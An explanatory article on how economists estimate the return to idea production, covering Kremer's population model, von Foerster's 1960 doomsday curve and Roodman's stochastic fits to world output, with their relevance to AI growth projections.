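# Historical estimates of the returns to idea production and their use in AI growth models

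## What a return to idea production is

Economists who study long-run growth treat technology as something that people produce. Researchers, engineers and tinkerers come up with ideas that let the same workers and machines make more than before. The return to idea production is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. If the return is 2, for example, one per cent more research effort eventually raises technology by two per cent.

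Both of those numbers come from serious attempts to measure the return. Economists have estimated it from world population growth since prehistory, from patent counts, and from US research spending and productivity since the 1930s, and their estimates differ widely. The differences now matter outside growth theory, because economists use returns estimated from human researchers in several models of AI-driven growth to project what happens once machines do the research.

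### Why the number of searchers matters

Most goods are rival, so if one family eats a loaf of bread, another family cannot. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, traces increasing returns to scale to this property. A firm that wants to make twice as many bicycles can build a second factory, hire a second workforce and buy twice as much steel, but it does not have to invent the bicycle again. Since doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output, doubling the stock of ideas as well must more than double it.

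The same property makes the number of people looking for ideas important. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Ten times as many people then produce ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Ten times as much bread, by contrast, would have to be divided among ten times as many people.

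This reasoning applies to the whole group of people who share ideas, which is usually much larger than one country. When Kremer wrote, Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, because Belgians had the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere. Comparing populous countries with small ones is therefore a poor way to estimate the return.

### The idea production function

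Much of the literature uses some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion. Economists also call it an idea production function:

Ȧ = θ·R^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ (read "A dot") is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. The usual stand-in for A is total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's labour and capital both grow by 1 per cent and its output grows by 3 per cent, its TFP has grown by about 2 per cent. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they estimate how much growth in labour, skills and capital contributed to a rise in output and attribute the rest to TFP. The result depends on how they make that estimate. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China after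 1978, where one set of researchers estimated TFP growth at 3.6 per cent a year and another, using a different series for real output, estimated it at near zero.

R is research effort. Studies of the distant past measure it by the whole population, and studies of modern economies measure it by the number of researchers or the money spent on research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace and accounts for units, but does not affect the return.

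The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the flow of ideas rises with more research effort at a given time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", λ falls below 1; at λ = 0.75, doubling the researchers raises the flow by only 68 per cent. Kremer also allows for a λ above 1, citing an older argument that people who live close together exchange more ideas and can specialise more. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. They argue that wages already correct for part of the problem, since less talented recruits earn less and so count for less, and that another value would change the size of the trend they find but not its direction.

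The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help people make later ones, as microscopes did in biology, and negative if people found the easy ideas first and the remaining ones are harder to find. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that if φ is negative enough and old knowledge also goes out of date, innovation can swing between high and low instead of settling down.

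Both λ and φ are elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay constant.

People mostly care about the growth rate of technology, not the absolute increment, so it helps to divide both sides of the equation by A:

Ȧ/A = θ·R^λ·A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

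β (beta) measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder as technology advances. It is easy to misread. A positive β does not require that old ideas get in the way of new ones. Take φ = 0.5, so that old ideas help. When technology has quadrupled, the same researchers add twice as much to it each year as they used to. But they are adding to a stock four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. Ideas can be getting easier to find in absolute terms while exponential growth gets harder to sustain, and it is the growth that β tracks.

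### From the equation to long-run growth

The return to research, r, is λ divided by β. When technology grows at a steady rate, that rate equals r times the growth rate of research input.

Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate g_R and technology at a constant rate g_A, with β above zero. The left side of the growth-rate equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. On the right, R^λ grows at λ times g_R, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times g_A. These have to cancel:

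λ·g_R = β·g_A, and so g_A = (λ/β)·g_R = r·g_R

In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 8 per cent a year when r is 2 and by about 1.3 per cent when r is 1/3. Kremer's estimates imply an r of 2, and Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy imply an r of roughly 1/3.

Growth models with a positive β are called semi-endogenous. Their growth is endogenous because it comes from research, but steady growth needs ever more research. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) expresses long-run growth as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort, so if effort stops growing, long-run growth falls to zero. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero and λ is one, so a constant number of researchers can keep growth going for ever, and doubling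 that number permanently doubles the growth rate. With a positive β, a one-time doubling of effort speeds up growth for a while and leaves technology 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, which is four times as high at r = 2 and 26 per cent higher at r = 1/3.

Growth can take decades to approach its long-run rate. Near the steady state, the gap between the current growth rate and the long-run one closes at a rate of λ·g_R. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, the gap takes about 17 years to halve when λ is 1 and about 35 years when λ is 0.5. Two economies with the same r could therefore respond to a burst of research at quite different speeds. The ratio determines where technology ends up relative to effort, but predicting the path there requires separate values of λ and β.

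### What happens when effort stays constant

Holding R fixed isolates the effect of β. Erdil and colleagues give the exact solution of the equation, and with constant effort it reduces to

A(t) = A(0)·(1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start and t is the number of years since. (At β = 0 this becomes ordinary exponential growth.) Suppose that technology begins by growing at 2 per cent a year and nobody ever adds a researcher.

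| β | Growth rate after 50 years | Technology after 50 years (start = 1) | Technology after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 2% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 4% | 4 | infinite |

If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls toward zero when β is above zero. Technology keeps improving, but each further 1% improvement takes longer than the one before. Growth is exponential only when β is exactly zero, and nothing holds an economy at that value. When β is below zero, each advance makes the next proportional advance easier, so growth accelerates.

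Cunningham and colleagues take evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors to mean that φ is well below 1, and therefore that β is above zero. If they are right, a fixed research workforce would produce slower and slower growth.

Research effort has not been fixed, though, partly because better technology can support more people or more laboratories. If effort rises in proportion to technology, replacing R with A in the growth-rate equation (and letting θ absorb any constant) gives a growth rate of θ·A^(λ−β). This rises over time when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than 1. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the extra effort more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

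### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Researchers who fit curves to the whole sweep of economic history often skip the separate parts of this loop and write down its overall effect:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is the quantity that grows, such as world population or gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). The constant s sets the pace of growth, and the scale exponent B describes how the growth rate depends on y. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits the form to three authors who in 1960 applied it to world population.

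When B = 0, the growth rate is s at every size, so growth is exponential. At a steady 1 per cent a year, y doubles about every 69 years. When B is positive, growth is hyperbolic because the growth rate rises with y, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If B = 1 and the growth rate starts at 1 per cent, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The infinite series of these intervals sums to 100 years, so y grows without limit as the hundredth year approaches.

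The general solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the starting size. The expression in brackets shrinks to zero, and y goes to infinity, at

t_c = y₀^(−B)/(s·B)

Since s·y₀^B is the initial growth rate, t_c equals 1/(B × initial growth rate). A starting rate of 2 per cent and a B of 0.5 give 100 years. This is the same case as the bottom row of the table above, because with constant effort a negative β is equivalent to a positive B. A small positive B delays the date at which y becomes infinite but does not remove it. With a B of 0.1 and a starting rate of 1 per cent, y becomes infinite after 1,000 years.

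Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. No population or economy can be infinite, so the equation has to stop holding before t_c. The equation does not determine when this happens, or whether growth would then level off or collapse.

### Comparing the notations

The main historical studies use different letters, and in some cases the same letter for different things.

| Quantity | Symbol | Kremer | Bloom and colleagues | Roodman |
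|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | R | population | spending divided by wages | spending in goods |
| Response of ideas to effort | λ | ψ | 1 (by assumption) | 1 (by assumption) |
| Effect of existing technology | φ | φ | 1 − β | φ_A |
| How fast proportional gains get harder | β | 1 − φ | β | 1 − φ_A |
| Return to research | r | ψ/(1 − φ) | 1/β | 1/(1 − φ_A) |
| Scale exponent | B | exponent on population | none | B |

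In Roodman's column, the research input is a share of the economy's output, which itself rises with technology, A. When he writes output in terms of the factors that determine it, the exponent on A becomes 1 + φ_A. Reading that exponent as φ would overstate how productive research is.

The estimate also depends on the unit of effort. The final, 2020 version of the Bloom paper reports a β of 3.1 for the American economy, equivalent to a φ of −2.1. Roodman recalculates it by dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages. Wages have risen faster than prices, so by this measure research effort has grown more for the same gain in TFP. β rises to 4.0, φ_A falls to −3.0, and the return falls from 0.32 to 0.25.

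B is a different quantity from r because it also depends on which inputs grow when output does. In Erdil and colleagues' model, output funds new capital, and capital drives research. Growth is hyperbolic if r exceeds 1 − α, where α is the exponent on capital in production, so with α at 0.3, r has to exceed 0.7. In Roodman's illustrative model, output also replenishes population and skills, and a constant level of output is unstable for any φ_A above −9, which corresponds to an r above 0.1. An r of 0.25 is therefore too low for accelerating growth in the first model but high enough in the second.

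## The model linking population to invention

Kremer infers the return to idea production from the size of the world's population, without using records of inventions or inventors. He can do this because he assumes that, for most of history, better technology increased the population rather than people's incomes. His model builds on one that Ronald Lee published in 1988. In both models, people invent, inventions let the land feed more people, and the larger population invents faster.

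Lee and Kremer disagree about why people invent. Lee adopted Ester Boserup's argument that people turn to new methods when the old ones can no longer feed them. Kremer finds this hard to reconcile with the historical record, in which incomes and the pace of invention rose together. If need drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it. His model relies only on the number of potential inventors.

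### How technology sets the population

Kremer writes output as Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α), where p is population and T is land. (Here α is the exponent on labour. In Erdil and colleagues' model the same letter is the exponent on capital.) Land is fixed, so he sets T to 1, and income per person is

y = A·p^(α−1)

He puts 1 − α, the exponent on land, at about one third, and calls that a generous estimate because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop. With that exponent, a 1 per cent increase in population on the same land lowers income per person by about a third of 1 per cent.

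The Malthusian assumption, named after Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. That level need not be bare subsistence. Suppose that better farming doubles A. Income doubles at first, more children survive, and the land becomes more crowded until income is back at ȳ. With an exponent on land of one third, this happens when the population is eight times its old size. In general,

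p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer assumes that better technology leads to larger populations. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. As a proxy for technology, they used the time since farming began in each country, and they relied only on the variation explained by the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication. Countries with better technology had much denser populations. The estimated effect on income per person was about a tenth as large and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

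That supports the assumption over very long periods, but it does not show how quickly population caught up. In Kremer's basic model, the adjustment is instantaneous. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate its speed from English wages and population between 1250 and 1870, and find it very slow. Doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. They estimate that after a plague, the population took between 115 and 356 years to recover half its loss, depending on whether they allow for changes in the number of days people worked.

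A lag of a few centuries hardly matters when Kremer compares 5000 BC with 4000 BC. It matters more after 1500, when his observations are a century apart or less.

### Why growth speeds up

In the simplest version of the model, each invention raises technology by the same percentage. Since more people produce proportionally more inventions, technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

Ȧ/A = g·p

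where g is research productivity per person. The Malthusian equation makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

ṗ/p = (1/(1−α))·(Ȧ/A)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

ṗ/p = (g/(1−α))·p

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, which means growth is hyperbolic with a scale exponent B of 1. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of the number of people, population would grow exponentially instead.

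Kremer then puts in the full idea production function, with population as research effort, so technology grows at a rate of g·p^λ·A^(−(1−φ)). Since income stays at ȳ, A is proportional to p^(1−α), and replacing A with this gives

ṗ/p ∝ p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

In Kremer's notation, which uses ψ for λ, the exponent is ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ). The first term is the benefit of more inventors. The second is the slowdown as ideas get proportionally harder to find, but the exponent on land, 1 − α, scales it down because a small improvement in technology supports a large increase in population. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, so that each inventor adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, population growth still accelerates, with an exponent of 2/3.

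The exponent is positive whenever r, the return to research, is greater than 1 − α. With Kremer's figure for land, growth accelerates in a Malthusian world if r is above one third.

The model so far assumes that people in the Stone Age were as inventive as people today. Kremer does let inventiveness rise with income, which could explain why some poor and populous countries invented little. This doesn't change his long-run result, because income in the Malthusian model always returns to the same level. However, Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that brain volume grew from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over Kremer's million years. He and two co-authors built a version of the model in which larger populations also produce more of the mutations that make people inventive. In this version, evolution explains part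 of the early acceleration, but its share shrinks towards zero once the population starts growing rapidly.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tests the simple model on 37 observations of world population from one million BC to 1990. He regresses the average annual growth rate over each interval on the population at its start. If technology improved independently of population, the slope should be zero and the intercept positive. In his data the slope is 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and the intercept is almost exactly zero. Each additional billion people is associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. The regression accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

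The table compares some of his data with what the slope alone implies.

| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Growth in the data (% a year) | Growth implied by the slope (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The growth rate the line predicts for 5000 BC is wrong by a factor of more than ten, but this barely affects the fit, because the predicted and actual rates are both tiny next to modern ones. Most of the 92 per cent of variation explained comes from the last two centuries. Kremer tries to correct for this by giving longer intervals more weight, since random shocks average out over them. The slope stays about the same, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained falls to 62 per cent.

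He also drops the observations before 200 BC, for which the population figures are based on archaeology instead of written records. With the remaining 27 observations, the slope is 0.537, or 0.548 with the weights. Three other sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

These regressions fix B at 1. When Kremer instead estimates the exponent using data up to 1960, he gets 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11. He stops in 1960 because falling birth rates may affect the later observations. Using all the data lowers the estimate to 1.03, and two versions without weights give 0.91 and 1.43. Kremer warns that a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well, so the regressions support only a rough estimate of B near 1.

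Historians' estimates of ancient populations contain large errors, and Kremer argues that random errors bias the results against his model. Suppose the world's population rose by 10 per cent over a century, from 200 million to 220 million. If historians put the first figure at 180 million, measured growth is 22 per cent. If they put it at 210 million, measured growth is about 5 per cent. Underestimates of the starting population therefore produce overestimates of growth, and vice versa. This creates a false negative relationship between population and growth, which lowers the measured slope, so the true slope should be steeper.

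The argument covers only random errors. Historians who filled gaps in the data with a theory in mind could have produced the pattern themselves. Kremer thought this unlikely for his main source, an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, because McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population jumping after a major invention and then levelling off. Later critics have trusted such figures less.

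### Joining ancient and modern growth

Even perfect population data would determine only the combination λ − (1−α)(1−φ), not λ and φ separately. Many pairs of values make this combination equal 1. One is λ = 0 and φ = 4, which means that technology accelerates by itself and people contribute nothing to it.

Kremer rules this pair out with modern evidence. If φ were 4, each doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up eightfold. He makes a similar argument against every φ above 1, which would make growth accelerate faster and faster. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century, but by at most another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth. If φ is no higher than 1, λ has to be about 1 or more.

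To get exact values he needs a second equation, and he takes it from the steady state of the idea production function, where technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. He assumes TFP growth of 2 per cent a year and population growth of 1 per cent in the economies that do most of the research. With α at 2/3, the two conditions are

modern growth: λ/(1−φ) = 2

ancient growth: λ − (1/3)(1−φ) = 1

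The first equation gives λ = 2(1−φ). Substituting this into the second gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so φ = 2/5 and λ, which Kremer calls ψ, is 6/5. With that λ, doubling the number of people multiplies the flow of ideas by about 2.3.

The return of 2 comes entirely from the modern equation, where it is 2 per cent divided by 1 per cent. The million years of population data only determine how that ratio splits into λ and φ, and the split depends heavily on the inputs. Solving the same two equations with other values gives the following results.

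| Return r, from modern growth | Exponent on land | φ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kremer) | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | −5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | no solution | no solution |
| 1/3 | 0.1 | −3.3 | 1.4 |

The land exponent of 0.49 is Bouscasse and colleagues' main estimate for England before industrialisation. Their simpler calculation, from wages and population before and after the Black Death, gives 0.70. Kremer uses 0.1 as an example for an economy with capital. Changing the exponent makes little difference when r is 2, but it determines whether a solution exists when r is 1/3.

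The choice of r matters more. Kremer measures modern research effort by population, as he does for the ancient world. If research effort is instead measured by the number of researchers, which has grown much faster than the population, Bloom and colleagues' estimates put r at about 1/3. With that r and Kremer's exponent on land, no pair of λ and φ can fit both periods. If the lower return is right, then either land mattered less than Kremer thought, the exponents have changed since ancient times, or a growing population and a growing research workforce are different kinds of input.

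Kremer also assumes that modern growth had already settled at its long-run rate, but his own numbers make that doubtful. With λ at 1.2 and population growing by 1 per cent a year, half of any gap between current and long-run growth would remain after 58 years, longer than the period from 1945 to 1990. If growth was still above its long-run rate, the true return is below 2.

### How falling fertility breaks the loop

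Taken literally, the simple model implies that population becomes infinite at a finite date, much like the equation three engineers used in 1960 to project an infinite population in November 2026. Kremer's full model avoids this result because population grows at a limited rate instead of adjusting instantly, and high incomes can reduce fertility.

Income per person grows at the rate of technological progress minus the drag from crowding:

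ẏ/y = Ȧ/A − (1−α)·(ṗ/p)

For income to stay level, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. While technology improves slowly, a slight rise in income is enough to produce that population growth. As the population grows, technology improves faster, so population has to grow faster to keep pace, which requires a higher income. Income therefore rises slowly even while the Malthusian loop is working.

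There is a limit to how fast a population can grow. If the limit is 2 per cent a year and the exponent on land is one third, population growth can absorb technological progress of about 0.67 per cent a year. Faster progress makes people permanently richer.

Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income up to some level y* and falls after it. He cites several reasons why richer people might have fewer children, including that parents with higher wages give up more income to spend time raising a child, especially when women's wages rise relative to men's, and that they spend more on each child's education. Once income passes y*, slower population growth reduces crowding, so income rises faster and fertility falls further. The model therefore predicts a demographic transition in which population growth slows because people become rich, without famine or ecological collapse.

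World population growth has followed this course, peaking at just over 2 per cent a year in 1963 and falling below 1 per cent by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The slope from Kremer's regression would imply growth of about 4 per cent a year at a population of nearly 8 billion. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Its central projection, as summarised by the policy institute IISD, has the population reaching about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

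Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak at 9 billion as early as 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They also find that recent fertility declines have increasingly come from poor and middle-income countries, and from poorer and less educated people. This fits Kremer's explanation less well, because in his model fertility falls because income has passed y*, so poor countries should be among the last to see a decline. Income probably explains only part of the transition.

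The transition removes technology's effect on population but not population's effect on technology. Once population stops growing, technological growth therefore falls towards zero, though slowly. With his φ of 2/5, a constant population and initial technological growth of 2 per cent a year, the growth rate would take 83 years to halve.

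## Fitting accelerating curves to world population and output

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population estimates in *Doomsday* (1960), 33 years before Kremer's paper. The curve reached infinity in late 2026.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists often expect a population to grow more slowly as it becomes crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for the same food, so their numbers eventually level off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that growth might instead speed up in a species able to communicate. People can form coalitions, and if these grow large enough, humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. Extra people then make everyone safer and better off. This argument is looser than Kremer's because it covers any benefit of cooperation, not only invention.

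They assumed that the growth rate depends on some power of the population, N, and used the data to find the power. They wrote the scale exponent B as 1/k, which gives the solution

N = K/τ^k

where τ (tau) is the number of years left until the singularity and K is another constant. They collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. Least squares gave a k of 0.990, a K of 179 billion and a singularity at 2026.87, with an error margin of 5.5 years either way. On average, the estimates lay about 7 per cent from the curve.

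Since k is almost exactly 1, the fitted population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles every time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would have taken about 34 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues also worked out how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Extended backward, the curve puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

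### How the forecast fared

The table compares the fitted curve with the population series that Roodman later assembled.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

For three decades, the world had slightly more people than the equation predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still above the predicted curve in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date.

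Population growth departed from the equation much earlier. The curve requires a growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left until it reaches infinity, which was 1.5 per cent in 1960 and 2.1 per cent in 1980. Actual growth exceeded this rate in the 1960s but fell below it in the mid-1970s. Population had built up a lead by then, so it took almost twenty more years to drop below the curve, and the equation still seemed accurate in 1990 to anyone who checked only the total.

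The world had around 8.3 billion people by October 2026, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The margin of error on the predicted date runs until 2032, but it only measures how precisely the old data determine the date if the equation is right. The equation has stopped applying, a possibility the margin of error doesn't cover.

### How seriously the authors meant it

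As the predicted date approached in the autumn of 2026, commentary appeared, including Javier Birchenall's retrospective in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that Birchenall covers the model's originality, early successes and eventual failure, but misses that the original paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, recalls that von Foerster wanted to show that a stationary model was hopeless, and to press people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

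The exact day was certainly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. MacEachern doubts that the authors believed humanity would end then, and thinks people still remember the article because of the theatrical date.

The curve was serious work, though. Von Foerster and colleagues screened their sources, reported error margins and wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. They made the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for the past two millennia, and ended the article by proposing a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", to hold population constant. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

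Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but von Foerster's article argues that people should have fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. So von Foerster and his coauthors thought a cut would be extraordinarily difficult to bring about, but it has happened, mostly without the taxes on large families they mentioned as one option.

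### Later curves

Roodman lists later researchers who fitted versions of the same kind of curve to world population or GWP, including Sergei Kapitza in 1996, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in 2001, and Andrey Korotayev in 2007. Most solved the growth equation first and then fitted the solution to the data as a function of time. Roodman complains that they do not describe their methods precisely and apparently give no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how much confidence their results deserve. Robin Hanson instead described the same history as a sum of exponential growth processes.

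### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman's paper, written in 2020 and posted on arXiv in May 2026, is the most careful statistical version of the idea. He mainly studies output, which suits a one-variable model better than population does. A society can reinvest output in the things that produce it, such as machines, schooling and research, whereas population growth also depends on economic conditions that the model leaves out.

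He objects to the use of nonlinear least squares in earlier work, including Kremer's estimate of the scale exponent. In that method, growth over each interval depends on the economy's size at the start, plus a random error. Suppose this correctly describes growth over five years. A lucky first five years leaves the economy larger, and since larger economies grow faster in this model, the luck also raises growth over the next five. Errors over ten years must therefore follow a different pattern from errors over five. But least squares uses the same formula for a decade, a century or a millennium, so its assumptions about different intervals contradict each other. The method probably also understates the chance of extreme outcomes.

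Roodman tested his method against the older least-squares approach by estimating B from simulated histories in which its true value was 0.552. The least-squares estimates were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.136 compared with 0.05 for his method, but they were not badly biased, averaging only 0.019 too high. His method was bound to do better in this test because the simulated histories came from his own model.

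That model lets chance act at every instant:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is output, and dY is its change over a tiny interval dt. The term with s is reinvestment, and the term with δ (delta) is steady depreciation if δ is negative. In the last term, dW is a random shock, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks.

The model is easier to follow in terms of X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as output Y grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Without depreciation or random shocks, X falls linearly over time and reaches zero at the singularity. Shocks make X fluctuate as it falls, so it may reach zero earlier or later. If output starts low enough for depreciation to outweigh reinvestment, X may instead drift upwards forever as output declines towards zero. The model can therefore give a probability that growth never explodes, which a fixed curve cannot do.

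Roodman chose this form of the random term because it gives exact formulas for the probabilities. But this form makes B control both the trend and the way shocks grow with the economy, so the model may misjudge how random history has been.

### The output series and the estimates

Roodman's preferred series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing $400 each, in 1990 dollars, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The early population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and most of the income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison has world estimates for AD 1, 1000 and 1500 but not for the dates between, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black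 Death made European survivors richer.

He gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones because they are less certain. He also prefers one observation per decade after 1950, because short-lived fluctuations in annual figures can lower the estimate of B.

| Data | B (standard error) | Median year of explosion | Implied return r |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, decades after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 1.25 |
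| From 10,000 BC, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 0.8 |
| From 1 million BC, decades after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 1.9 |
| From 1 million BC, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 1.1 |

With a B of 0.55, each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by nearly half. Exponential growth fits the data far worse, and a statistical test decisively rejects it. In the preferred version, output becomes infinite, or "explodes", by 2047 in half of the simulated futures that start from 2019. The standard error on that date is eight years.

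The last column converts B into a return to research using Roodman's formula linking B to φ_A, the effect of existing technology on research. His preferred φ_A is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so it is not clearly different from zero. The implied return of 1.25 is five times his figure of 0.25 for the United States since 1930. The conversion depends on the assumption that capital, labour and skills all grow along with output.

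In the preferred version of the model, the probability that growth never explodes is about 8 × 10^−70. It is so small because, at 2019 output, reinvestment in the fitted equation is much stronger than depreciation and random shocks. The figure is not an estimate of the real-world odds, because it leaves out anything outside the model, such as falling birth rates or a shortage of resources.

From 10,000 BC, the preferred version of the model gives a chance of about one in six billion that growth would never explode. The version fitted to all the data since one million BC puts that chance at 98 per cent starting from that date, which would make human civilisation a fluke. One explanation Roodman offers is that the odds really were that poor, and only a species that took off could look back and write such a paper. The other is that the model is missing something important, which he thinks is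 surely the case.

### How the fit handles the last two centuries

The model fits well for most of the period since 10,000 BC, with actual output usually between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But consecutive errors tend to go in the same direction. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall at successively higher percentiles of the model's predictions, and from 1960 onwards each observation falls at a lower percentile than the last. Growth was faster than the model predicts during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower since 1960, a pattern that is clearer when Roodman predicts each observation using only the data before it.

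Roodman's fitted values imply that an economy of 2019's size should grow by about 7 per cent a year, but the world economy grew by about 3 per cent. His forecast of a singularity in 2047 assumes that growth will jump immediately to the higher rate. If growth instead accelerated from 3 per cent with the same B, the singularity would come around 2080.

Errors in the ancient data have a fairly small effect on the estimated date. When Roodman lowers all the output figures by a margin that reflects their uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest figures, B falls to 0.49 and the median year moves to 2050. Raising them by the same margin gives 0.62 and 2043. These tests cover only errors that all run in the same direction.

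Another of his checks casts more doubt on the forecast date. He ends the series in 2000 to compare it with a rival series by the economist Bradford DeLong. With data only to 2000, Roodman's series gives a median explosion date of 2031, and DeLong's gives 2022, which has already passed. The evidence for acceleration over the whole period holds up under these changes, but adding the nineteen years of data after 2000 makes Roodman's median date sixteen years later.

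The model also does poorly with other series. For population, it gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate from all his data, and a median explosion date of 2175. For income per person, which barely changed for millennia and then rose rapidly, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BC. One variable with fixed parameters can't produce both a long Malthusian stagnation and a sudden escape from it.

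### Acceleration when ideas get harder to find

A B above zero is compatible with the modern evidence that research is becoming less productive, provided that research effort grows fast enough. Roodman's example economy shows how better technology could pay for that growth. It has exponents of 0.3 each on capital, population and skills, and 0.1 on a fixed stock of natural resources. Suppose that capital, population and skills all keep pace with output in the long run. Then

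Y = A·Y^0.9, and so Y = A^10

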